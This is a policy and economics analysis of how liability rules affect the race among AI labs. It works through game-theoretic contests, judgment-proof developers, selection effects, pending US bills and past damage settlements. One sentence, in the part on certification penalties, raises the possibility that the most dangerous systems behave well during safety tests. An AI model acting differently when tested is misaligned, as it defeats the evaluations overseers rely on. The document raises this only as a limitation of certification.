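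A payment that only the leader owes affects the choice between leading and following. Liability L lowers the leader's payoff by pL and leaves the follower's unchanged, so a player prefers to lead only above (I + pL) ÷ (1 − p).

| Value of a safe system above which... | No liability | Liability of 200 | Liability of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player prefers to lead | 125 | 175 | 625 |
| The leader breaks even | 375 | 425 | 875 |
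| Deployment benefits the two players together | 625 | 625 | 625 |

(The table treats liability as a transfer, so it does not affect the combined benefit.)

Deployment benefits the players together only above 625 because both face the chance of ruin. Tan's double-liability rule raises the racing threshold to the same 625 by setting the leader's liability at 2,000, twice the ruin to each player. A liability of 1,000, which covers only the other player's ruin, would be too low. The leader also suffers its own ruin, but its expected loss from that is the same whether it leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice unless the liability covers it too.

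Tan says this rule eliminates the suicide region. This is true if the region is measured against the social optimum, because players no longer deploy when the combined benefit is negative. But the leader may still deploy at an expected loss, because liability raises its break-even point as much as the racing threshold, leaving the gap between them at 250. With a liability of 2,000, for example, a leader deploys at a value of 700 even though it expects to lose 140, because it would lose 200 by following.

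The result also changes if each player thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a player puts the risk of ruin at 20% if it leads and 25% if its rival does. If ruin costs 1,000, leading appears to save it 5% of that, or 50, so it prefers to lead whenever a safe system is worth more than 62.5. If ruin cost more than 2,000, it would prefer to lead even if a safe system were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. When ruin costs 1,000, a liability of 250 would offset the premium and restore the threshold of 125.

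### How far the cancellation goes

Tan's comparison assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If neither deploys, both receive zero. When the value is 200, a player that expects its rival to wait would rather wait too, because leading would give it −140 instead of zero. Both waiting is then as stable as both racing.

In this version of the game, a larger catastrophe makes a player more willing to wait if it is unsure whether its rival will deploy in the meantime. With ruin at 1,000, the player prefers to wait if the chance that its rival deploys is below 70%. With ruin at 10,000, that threshold rises to 97%. The size of the catastrophe cancels out completely only when the rival is certain to deploy. A liability of 200 also encourages waiting, raising the threshold from 70% to 90% when ruin is 1,000.

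Other models support this more hopeful possibility. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is high enough, each firm will stop if it sees its rival stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries can each race or observe a moratorium, and racing improves a country's odds of winning but lowers safety from 1 to 0.85. Suppose the two countries are equal, uncertainty about who will win is moderate (0.3 in the model's units), and 0.85 is the chance that a racing winner's AI is safe. If a disaster leaves both with nothing, a country benefits from breaking the moratorium only if losing to a country with safe AI would give it less than about 24% of what the winner gets.

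Tan discusses a similar RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which restraint is stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the first-mover advantage. Tan replies that the model applies to players before a race begins, but players already in a race must take their rival's acceleration as given. The disagreement is therefore about what each player believes its rival will do, which the algebra of cancellation cannot settle.

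The cancellation also depends on the leader and the follower facing the same p. In the contest at the start of this section, labs choose p themselves. If both labs suffer R in a disaster, in addition to the winner's loss of the prize and its liability, each chooses

**p = V ÷ (3(V + L) + 2R)**

With no liability, a shared loss equal to the prize lowers the risk from 33% to 20%, and one ten times as large lowers it to 4%. A dollar of shared loss has two-thirds as much effect as a dollar of liability. Both discourage a lab from making its own system more dangerous, but liability also discourages it from winning, because only the winner pays. A lab suffers the shared loss whoever wins, so the loss cancels out when the lab compares winning with losing. This cancellation removes a third of the deterrent effect here and all of it in Tan's model.

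Tan also argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to new rules, because it would only raise the players' estimate of R. But a disaster might also raise their estimate of p. In the example, if players came to think the risk was 50% instead of 20%, the racing threshold would rise from 125 to 200.

### When the leader pays, and how much

Tan's text and equations describe different payments. In the text, the leader must deposit money before deployment and loses the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. In the equation, the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, an outcome with a 20% chance in the example.

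| Deposit | Racing threshold if paid only after harm | Racing threshold if paid in every case |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 175 | 375 |
| 400 | 225 | 625 |
| 2,000 | 625 | 2,625 |

If the leader is certain to forfeit the deposit, a deposit of twice the *expected* ruin, or 400, is enough to reach the social optimum. A deposit of 2,000 would delay deployment far beyond the optimum. The double-liability rule therefore follows from the equation but not from the policy described in the text.

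Tan recognises that a payment triggered by human extinction would be useless, because nobody would be left to receive it. It would not deter the leader either, who would already have lost everything. A penalty for deploying without a certificate avoids this problem because it can be charged before any harm occurs, but it is no longer liability for harm. A developer with a certificate pays no penalty even if its system is unsafe, so the result depends on how well the certifier can detect danger.

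Tan expects such a penalty to help against every kind of disaster, because the same alignment failures could cause both survivable accidents and extinction. This is plausible if the certificate tests for those shared causes, but less so if the most dangerous systems behave well during tests.

Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. The rule is more useful for disasters that have a finite cost and that a society could survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Smaller deposits also have some effect, because every increase in L raises the racing threshold. In the example, a deposit of 200 paid only after harm raises the threshold by 50, a tenth of the increase needed to reach the social optimum.

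Tan also concedes that a leader might rationally accept a large penalty if losing the race meant losing its independence. The equations leave out this loss, because a follower that survives receives nothing. If the follower instead lost 500 by falling behind a leader with a safe system, finishing first rather than second would be worth V + 500, and without liability each player would race even if AGI had no value of its own.

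The social optimum instead rises from 625 to 1,125, because the follower's loss now counts against deployment. Raising the racing threshold to that level would require a liability of 6,000, three times the amount under Tan's rule. The liability must increase this much because the leader pays only in the 20% of cases that end in disaster but gains power over the follower in the other 80%.

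## Models in which some rivals cannot pay

In the contest and patent race models, a developer pays whatever it owes, but rivals in an actual race may differ widely in how much can be collected from them.

### The judgment-proof problem

People and companies are judgment-proof if they cannot pay for all the harm they may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how they respond to liability. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000, so the other $70,000 of harm gives that person no reason to be more careful. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and spend too little on running it safely.

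Shavell found that under strict liability, parties with very few assets take no care, and that above that level care rises with assets. In an invented example, a test costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%, which prevents $10 million of expected harm. A developer that can pay the full $10 billion runs the test, but one with $500 million skips it because it would save only $500,000 of expected liability. The test saves a developer more than it costs only if the developer has more than $1 billion to lose.

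Judgment-proof developers respond better to negligence than to the strict liability that Weil prefers. If the test counts as part of reasonable care, running it saves a developer with $500 million from a 0.3% chance of losing everything. That is worth $1.5 million, more than the test costs, so the developer runs it. The minimum assets a developer needs for the test to be worth running fall from $1 billion to about $333 million. This advantage depends on courts knowing which tests a careful developer would run.

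Insurance could increase what claimants can collect, but judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that this person would otherwise escape. Insurance can also make customers less careful if the insurer cannot see their precautions.

### Precautions that insolvent firms neglect or overdo

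Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, show that when a firm cannot pay for all the harm it causes, its incentive to take a precaution depends on whether the precaution makes an accident less likely, as a ship's radar does, or less harmful, as lifeboats do. If an accident will bankrupt the firm anyway, the firm gains nothing by making the accident smaller. For an AI developer, safety tests before release may make an accident less likely, and a system for shutting a model down quickly may limit the harm.

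Suppose a developer with $10 billion faces a 1% chance of a disaster. A shutdown system would limit the harm to $8 billion instead of $50 billion. This would lower expected harm by $420 million, but because the developer can pay at most $10 billion, its expected liability would fall by only $20 million, from $100 million to $80 million. If the system costs $50 million, the developer doesn't install it.

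The same developer may then test too much. Without the shutdown system, a disaster costs it $10 billion instead of $8 billion, so a test that lowers the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point saves it $10 million instead of $8 million. It will pay $9 million for a test that would not be worth the money with the system in place. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, call this a substitution effect.

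A firm may also take excessive care because money it spends on precautions is no longer there for claimants to take. If the chance of a ruinous accident is 30%, a dollar of safety spending costs the firm only 70 cents on average, because claimants would have taken that dollar 30% of the time.

Cristian Trout points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this discount hardly matters for rare catastrophes. If the chance of disaster is 1%, a dollar of care costs the firm 99 cents. The firm then takes too much care only if its remaining assets after paying for precautions are at least 99% of the harm. A developer facing a $10 billion disaster would need at least $9.9 billion left, and one with much less would take too little care.

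Higher damages can make the problem worse. If the shutdown system cost $10 million, the developer would install it to save $20 million of expected liability. But if courts doubled the damages, the developer would owe $16 billion even with the system. It would lose its $10 billion either way, so the system would save it nothing. A multiplier of 41, as in the example from Baumann and Heine's patent race, could have this effect on almost any developer. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest contrast firms that cannot pay in full with firms that can pay but often escape being sued. If half of the second group escape, doubling the damages restores their reason to take care.

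### A contest between unequal labs

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists the judgment-proof problem and the race itself among the main reasons AI companies invest too little in safety. The two interact when rivals differ in what they can pay. In 2025, Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb a sudden $20 billion liability, but that the same liability would probably bankrupt start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere.

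The two-lab contest can include this difference. As before, a lab's chance of winning is proportional to the risk it accepts. Lab A now has a liability of L_A and lab B a liability of L_B. If a disaster destroys the prize, lab A stops adding risk when

**p_B × V = (V + L_A) × (p_A² + 2 × p_A × p_B)**

Lab B's condition is the same with the labels swapped. If the winner keeps the prize after a disaster, L_A replaces V + L_A, and no lab can go above 100%. Total risk in the table is the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster.

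| | Disaster destroys the prize; A pays V, B pays nothing | Winner keeps the prize; A pays V, B pays a tenth of V |
|---|---|---|
| Risk lab A accepts | 19% | 41% |
| Risk lab B accepts | 28% | 100% |
| Lab B's chance of winning | 60% | 71% |
| Total risk | 25% | 83% |
| Total risk if neither lab is liable | 33% | 100% |
| Total risk if both labs pay V | 17% | 33% |

The more reckless lab gains ground in both cases, yet the race is safer than it would be without liability. It is still much more dangerous than if both labs could pay.

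If a disaster would destroy the prize, making lab A liable also makes lab B more careful, even though B owes nothing. Lab A's caution makes B more likely to win, so B has less need for shortcuts and more reason to protect the prize. Adding a third lab, C, that also pays nothing would weaken this effect, because B and C would still push each other to go faster. With three labs, making only lab A pay V would reduce total risk from 40% to 34%, and risk would stay close to a third however much more A owed.

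When the winner keeps the prize, lab B has no such reason to hold back. It would accept 100% risk unless it could pay more than about 23% of the prize.

### When liability makes the race more dangerous

The labs in the contest start out equally reckless. If one lab is already careful, making it slightly more careful may do more harm than good, because doing so gives its rival the lead.

In a hypothetical race, a careful lab's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a reckless lab's system has a 20% chance. If the labs are equally likely to win, the total risk is 12.5%. Liability then leads the careful lab to lower its risk to 4%, but doing so delays that lab and raises the reckless lab's chance of winning to 70%. The total risk rises to 15.2%.

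| | Calculation | Change in total risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Care effect | 50% × (4% − 5%) | −0.5 |
| Selection effect | 20% × (20% − 4%) | +3.2 |
| Both | | +2.7 |

The care effect is the change in risk that would have occurred if the odds had stayed equal. The selection effect is the shift in the odds, 20 percentage points, multiplied by the gap between the two labs' risks. Because that gap is wide, a small shift would cancel the benefit of the care effect. The race becomes more dangerous once the reckless lab's chance of winning exceeds about 53%.

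In the contest, the care effect is larger because lab A has more risk to cut. When a disaster destroys the prize, the care effect (both labs taking greater care) lowers the total risk by 10 percentage points, and the selection effect (lab B's better odds) raises it by 1 point. When the winner keeps the prize, the care effect lowers the total risk by 29 points and the selection effect raises it by 12.

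Raising lab A's liability further can still backfire. Suppose the winner keeps the prize and lab B pays nothing. If lab A's liability rises from V to ten times V, lab A lowers its risk from 41% to 5%, but this raises lab B's chance of winning from 71% to 95% and the total risk from 83% to 96%. With these odds, the race is safest when lab A's risk is 41% of lab B's. Further caution by lab A makes the race more dangerous unless lab B also becomes more careful.

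Lab B becomes more careful if it has something to lose. If it can pay even a tenth of the prize, the total risk in the last example falls from 96% to 61%, because a lab that is almost certain to win will almost certainly be the one that pays for a disaster. If a disaster would destroy the prize, raising lab A's liability from V to 10V lowers the total risk from 25% to 14%, even though lab B still pays nothing.

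These results also assume that taking care slows a lab down. If a lab can make its system safer by spending money without losing time, its caution does not help its rival, and the selection effect disappears.

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, expects selection to work the other way. In *A guide to crafting a liability regime*, it argues that if courts regularly held developers responsible when others misused their general-purpose tools, only the largest companies might be able to afford to develop AI. The two predictions may apply to different harms. Frequent lawsuits over ordinary misuse could bankrupt a small company but not a large one. But a small company that caused a rare $100 billion disaster could lose no more than its own assets.

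A rule could also deliberately exclude rivals that cannot pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examines rules that require a firm to hold enough assets or insurance before taking part in a dangerous activity. These rules can make firms more careful, but they may also keep out firms whose work would be worthwhile. In a race, keeping out a reckless firm would be another benefit.

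However, a leader that can pay damages may still not be careful. In *Tort law under oligopolistic competition*, Mondello and Salies (2016) find that competition lowers an industry's overall safety under every liability regime they study. A stronger firm may use its advantage in safety to produce more instead of keeping its safety level high.

### Few assets, optimism and indifference

Lab B may be reckless because it has few assets, because it underestimates the danger, or because it does not care what happens after it wins. A larger award affects Lab B differently in each case. The table shows what happens when courts raise the award from V to three times V, assuming that Lab A is solvent and judges the danger correctly and that a disaster destroys the prize.

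| Why lab B is reckless | Lab B's chance of winning | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay nothing | Rises from 60% to 70% | Falls from 25% to 19% |
| It can pay, but thinks its system is half as dangerous as it is | Stays at 60% | Falls from 25% to 12% |
| It cares only about winning | Rises from 82% to 89% | Rises from 86% to 91% |

At the lower award, the optimistic lab behaves the same as the insolvent one. It halves its estimate of the chance of losing both the prize and the damages, which total 2V. The optimistic lab responds directly to a larger award, but the insolvent lab responds only to the resulting change in its rival's behaviour.

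A company with few assets can still have a lot to lose, since bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which such a firm may take more care than a fully solvent one if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes even less care than its lack of assets would suggest. Trout thinks poor profits are the main threat to many AI start-ups, because they are losing money quickly and are more likely to fail by falling behind than by causing a catastrophe.

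Guerreiro and colleagues explain why charging developers for harm fails to correct their optimism. In their model, a developer can release its product to everyone at once, or test it on a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it widely. The more people use the product, the more it may harm everyone else.

If the developer and the public expect the same harm, a charge equal to the actual harm leads the developer to make the best decision. A developer that is more optimistic than the public expects a smaller charge. Suppose a product would earn $1 billion, and the public expects it to cause $2 billion of harm but the developer expects only $200 million. The developer releases it, expecting to keep $800 million after paying the charge. A developer that was certain its product was harmless would release it under any such charge, because it would expect to pay nothing.

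A charge collected before release avoids that mistake, because the regulator bases the charge on its own estimate. If the developer must pay $2 billion in advance, it will not release the product, whatever it believes about the danger. But it may still run too large a trial. Suppose a trial would show whether the product is safe, a safe product is worth $1 billion, and the trial is expected to cause $500 million of harm. If the public thinks there is a 40% chance that the product is safe, the trial is worth $400 million, less than the expected harm, and should not go ahead. A developer that puts the chance at 90% values the trial at $900 million, so it will pay a $500 million charge to run it.

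The regulator could add a surcharge for optimism, but if it asked developers what they believed, they would pretend to be pessimistic so they could pay less. A single rate for all developers would be too low for the most optimistic and too high for others.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator limit the number of users in the trial, then use the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the public, so each wants a trial at least as large as the limit and runs one at the limit. The regulator does not need to know what any developer believes. Unlike charges for actual harm, the policy also works when developers cannot pay for all the harm.

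This conclusion assumes that the regulator's estimate of the danger is correct. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charges for actual harm work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risks, and damages are easy to enforce. The model also leaves out the possibility that a race favours optimists. If labs' estimates of the danger differ, the lab with the lowest estimate has the least reason to slow down, so it is more likely to win.

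An indifferent developer may understand the danger and have enough money to pay, but still care more about winning. Trout suggests that some leaders of AI companies may think this way, because they believe that whoever builds AGI first will decide the fate of humanity. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident, though this is an intuition about only two people.

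## One liability rule for all domestic developers

If liability makes only the careful lab more careful, the reckless lab gains ground. A rule that costs every domestic developer the same might avoid this, because they would all slow down together. The rule would then set a minimum level of safety without changing who leads. The model of a two-lab contest supports this argument only under conditions that existing companies and proposed laws do not fully meet.

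### Why equal liability can leave the odds unchanged

Suppose lab A is better at AI research than lab B, so that A wins 75% of the time when both accept the same risk. A's chance of winning is then 3p_A ÷ (3p_A + p_B). As before, a disaster destroys the prize, V, and the winner also has to pay L.

| Liability | Risk lab A accepts | Risk lab B accepts | Lab A's chance of winning | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
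| None | 25% | 40% | 66% | 30% |
| Equal to the prize | 13% | 20% | 66% | 15% |
| Ten times the prize | 2.3% | 3.6% | 66% | 2.8% |

The weaker lab takes more risk to make up for its lower skill. Liability multiplies both labs' risks by the same fraction, V ÷ (V + L), and A's chance of winning does not change.

The reason is that winning is worth V − p(V + L), which equals V × (1 − p × (V + L)/V). If L equals V, this is V × (1 − 2p). When both labs halve their risk, 2p equals the old p, so winning is worth as much as it was without liability. The odds of winning are also unchanged, because they depend only on the ratio of the two risks. Each lab therefore faces the same decision as before with every risk level halved, and chooses half its old risk. The argument works for any number of labs.

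Calling this effect a "floor" is slightly inaccurate, because a floor would stop every lab at the same minimum standard, and B remains more than one and a half times as dangerous as A.

The result also holds if one lab underestimates its own danger, as in an earlier example. If a catastrophe also hurts the loser, the odds of winning change only slightly. In the example, A's chance of winning stays between 66% and 67%, whatever the sizes of the liability and the shared loss.

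### What changes the odds

The odds of winning shift whenever V ÷ (V + L) differs between labs. If liability cuts one lab's risk to half its former level and another's to a sixth, the first lab gains as much advantage as it would from being three times as skilled. Unequal assets shift the odds in this way, as in the contest where one lab could not pay.

A uniform liability rule can also favor the lab that expects the larger prize. Suppose two equally skilled labs face the same liability, but one expects to gain $300 billion from winning and the other $100 billion. Without liability, each wins half the time. With a liability of $100 billion, the lab with the larger expected prize wins 56% of the time, and with $1 trillion it wins 64%. Total risk still falls, from 33% without liability to 21% and then 5%. The favored lab may expect a larger prize only because it is more convinced that one lead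 will bring the next.

Claims may also succeed more often against one developer than another, for example because the first developer's system leaves better records. Suppose courts would award damages of ten times the prize, and claims succeed half the time against one developer but only a tenth of the time against an equally skilled rival. The rival then wins the race 66% of the time and accepts a 13% risk, about twice the first developer's. Total risk is 11%, compared with 6% if claims succeeded half the time against both.

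If the winner keeps the prize after a disaster, liability can change the odds of winning even when it is equal for both labs. Without liability, A and B both accept a 100% risk, and A, the better lab, wins 75% of the time. Once the liability exceeds about 40% of the prize, both labs take less risk and A wins 66% of the time. Raising the liability further doesn't change these odds.

Caution may also delay some labs more than others. In Gan's model, the odds of winning depend only on the gaps between labs' arrival dates, and a head start of about nine months doubles them. The model therefore matches the contest if halving risk delays every lab equally. But a careful lab may already have taken the quick precautions, so halving its risk may take longer. Suppose two evenly matched labs run risks of 4% and 20%, and liability makes both halve them, which takes the careful lab a year and the reckless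 one six months. In Gan's model, the reckless lab's chance of winning then rises from 50% to 61%, but total risk still falls from 12% to 6.9%.

### Restraint by one lab and by all

A common rule may also help because a lab under less pressure from its rivals needs fewer shortcuts. In the contest between equal labs, a liability equal to the prize lowers each lab's risk from 33% to 17%. If only one lab were liable and its rival's risk stayed at 33%, the liable lab's risk would fall only to 19%. Each lab's caution therefore reinforces the other's, but this effect accounts for less than 3 percentage points of the 17-point fall.

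Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggested to the University of Chicago Harris School that companies may want common rules for this reason. In the model he built with Dziuda and Polborn, giving each firm more resources lowers the chance of doom when firms are few enough that AGI has a positive expected value for them. A liability rule that forced firms to set aside large sums before any accident could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated market, unless the incentive to be careful outweighed the loss of resources.

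Gan's results show that a single lab can achieve little. The starting point is the three-lab race described earlier, where the research share is 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Share of computing power that the restrained lab spends on capability research | Rivals' response | Chance of catastrophe if one lab is restrained | Chance if all three are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
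| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even when one lab almost stops, its rivals slow only partly, and in some races they would not slow at all. Gan finds that a small slowdown by one lab leads rivals to slow only if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. The prize must be more than three times that value with three labs, and more than eight times with four. Below those levels, rivals speed up instead. The self-reinforcing effect therefore occurs only in some races, and by itself is a weak reason to expect one company's caution to spread.

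A promise by all the labs would not hold in Gan's model either, because each would gain by breaking it. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan expects it to have no effect on speed, since it is voluntary, contains no penalties and sets no limit on development speed. Equal liability would at least attach a cost to dangerous speed, but it would be weaker than Gan's common rule, which fixes each lab's research share directly instead of letting the lab weigh the cost against the prize.

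### A model bill for strict liability

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a draft law for American states to adopt. The act would declare the development of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that covers blasting and storing explosives. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and could not defend themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

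Any of these outcomes would trigger liability:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths, injuries and property damage can accumulate over 12 months. An accident that killed 60 people and destroyed $500 million of property would fall below every threshold, so its victims would have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place.

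The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few labs hold the evidence about design and testing. Strict liability would remove that obstacle for claims against every covered developer. A developer is covered if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and controls a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The bill puts the figure in brackets, so a state could choose another.

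This threshold creates the first inequality. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that size limits can miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. A rival that never did a large enough training run would owe nothing under the bill, however capable its model. But a company that has crossed the threshold cannot avoid liability by releasing a smaller model, because the threshold applies to the developer's largest training run, not to the model that caused the damage.

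The bill also requires neither insurance nor a minimum level of capital, so it leaves developers' assets unequal. When several frontier developers contributed to a model, claimants can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that developer must then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose a disaster causes $10 billion of harm, for which a rich developer is 20% responsible and a developer with only $1 billion is 80% responsible. The rich developer pays $9 billion instead of $2 billion. Victims receive full compensation, but the rule increases the rich developer's liability without making the poorer developer more careful.

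Developers that publish their model weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, would face a different rule. They would pay for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release, even if somebody else had modified the model. Liability for closed models would have no five-year limit or foreseeability test, but their developers can monitor users and shut a model down. It is unclear which group would have the advantage. The treatment of openness also matters for the race. Gan finds that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Releasing weights after a delay would slow them much less, because the developer keeps its head start until the release.

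The bill would exempt universities and independent companies that deploy, host or resell a frontier developer's model. These exemptions matter less for the race if such organisations do not compete to build the strongest systems. But they mean the bill would give a customer no reason to ask whether its supplier could pay for a disaster.

### Liability rules and shields in late 2026

The frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The Carnegie Endowment describes a wider shift among state legislators from liability to transparency after the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Federal legislation is also moving slowly, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway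 AI* (2026) identifies lawsuits under existing law as one of the main near-term ways to get redress.

Several pending proposals would add liability for particular products or harms. A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026) reported in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that it was still in committee in mid-November. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026) described in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Rules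 this specific would create more liability for a company that sells chatbots or agents than for one that keeps its best systems for internal research, even if both were racing for the same prize.

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate product liability bill, treats a developer's customers differently than the Future of Life Institute's draft does. According to the National Law Review, a company that deploys an AI system could ask a court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer cannot pay, the customer could still be liable. This would give customers a reason to avoid thinly capitalised developers or to demand that they carry insurance. Either response would shift some of the cost of a disaster back to labs that could not pay the damages themselves.

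Other proposals would reduce liability. One approach is to offer developers immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the reasoning that companies with less fear of lawsuits may be more open about their practices. Illinois bill SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, takes a similar approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) summarises it as protecting frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, developers would also need a public safety plan. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable for certain harms to children.

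In the contest, shielding every lab completely would leave the odds unchanged, as equal liability does, but total risk would return to 30%. An exception for recklessness could improve on that by making only the most dangerous labs pay, so that the selection effect would favour careful ones. However, courts would have to recognise recklessness reliably, and a lab that was dangerous but not provably reckless would still pay nothing.

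Federal law could also stop states from acting. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, which Trahan wrote with Representative Jay Obernolte, would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state law modelled on the Future of Life Institute's bill might fall under that ban, because it declares development itself abnormally dangerous. Senate negotiators considered a different package, which would have overridden state AI laws, required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe releases, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the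 end of September.

Equal treatment does not strictly require a single federal rule. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply to developers based anywhere, provided that the harm reached the state or people there could use the model. If all the leading developers offer their models nationwide, one state's law could therefore apply to all of them.

### Foreign rivals

A domestic rule may have less force against foreign developers. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that strong liability in one country could push AI development into countries with weaker rules. A foreign developer can still be sued in a country where it harms people, but if it has few assets there, the victims may win a judgment they cannot collect. Weil suggests treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's liability judgments.

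Access to the domestic market also gives courts leverage over foreign developers. The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making its system available there. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a developer without an agent could not deploy any AI system in the country, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it from doing so.

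An agent makes a developer easier to sue, but does not provide money to pay the claims. Excluding developers from the market for not paying would be the stronger threat. Suppose a foreign developer has $2 billion of assets in the United States and expects $20 billion of future profit there. If it would lose both by refusing to pay, it should be willing to pay a judgment of up to $22 billion. A developer that earns little in the United States would have much less to lose. Exclusion is also a weak threat against a company that publishes its weights, since Americans could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

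The foreign developers closest to the lead publish their models' weights, and by the estimates described earlier they trail by three or four months. Whether a domestic rule gives them the lead depends on how its delay compares with that gap. If Gan's odds applied to a race between one domestic and one foreign lab, a four-month lead would give the domestic lab a 57% chance of winning. A three-week delay would lower this to 56%, and a one-year delay to 35%. These figures assume that the foreign lab's pace stays the same. If it advances partly by copying the domestic lab, the delay would slow it too.

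*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that capabilities spread so quickly that a burst of unregulated development gives a lead of months rather than years. Such a short lead weakens the case for giving up safety rules to stay ahead. Delay is still a concern, since rivals only a few months behind could also overtake quickly. The argument is strongest if a temporary lead has little lasting value.

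Liability has the least influence when the rival is a government. Weil notes that many governments are immune from suit by default, and that even when a government waives its immunity, its officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss. The United States would face the same problem if it nationalised its leading labs, because a rule that had treated private developers equally would then have little effect on the people deciding how fast to develop AI.

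## Damage awards compared with the value of leading

The models so far used invented figures for both the liability, L, and the prize, V. The largest liability bills on record range from tens of billions of dollars to about $200 billion, and companies usually paid them over many years. By comparison, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19, 2026.

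### The largest bills so far

| Case | Total | What it covered | How long payment took | Share of Anthropic's first-day value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco settlement, 1998 | $206 billion | Claims by 46 US states for the cost of treating smokers | 25 years, with further payments after that | 12% |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | About $65 billion | Clean-up, lost income, environmental damage and fines | From 2010 to the early 2030s | 3.7% |
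| Opioid settlements | More than $50 billion | Claims by state and local governments against drug makers, distributors and pharmacies | Up to 18 years, mostly from 2022 | 3% |
| Volkswagen diesel scandal, 2015 | About $35 billion | Buying back and repairing cars, fines and pollution projects | Mostly within five years | 2% |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, settled 2025 | $1.5 billion | Copying of pirated books | Two years, to September 2027 | 0.09% |

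(Totals are in the dollars of the time. Four more states settled with the tobacco companies separately, for about $40 billion.)

These totals include more than damages. BP's $65 billion, the company's own 2018 estimate, includes clean-up costs and fines, and Volkswagen's includes repairs. Some companies also passed on the cost. The tobacco companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack when they signed their settlement, so smokers paid for much of it.

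AI developers have paid far less. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for downloading pirated copies of their books to train its Claude models. Lawyers on both sides call the $1.5 billion settlement the largest copyright recovery in American history, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. It equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Other suits against AI developers are still pending. Bartz is an imperfect guide to other cases, because copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, and no such range exists for a blackout or an epidemic.

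### Why companies pay less than the harm

Proving causation can take decades. Smokers began suing in 1954, and the tobacco companies avoided paying them damages for more than 40 years, largely by blaming the smokers' own choices and other causes of disease. In the Volkswagen case, by contrast, investigators could identify every car that carried the cheating software, and American buybacks began about a year after the scandal became public.

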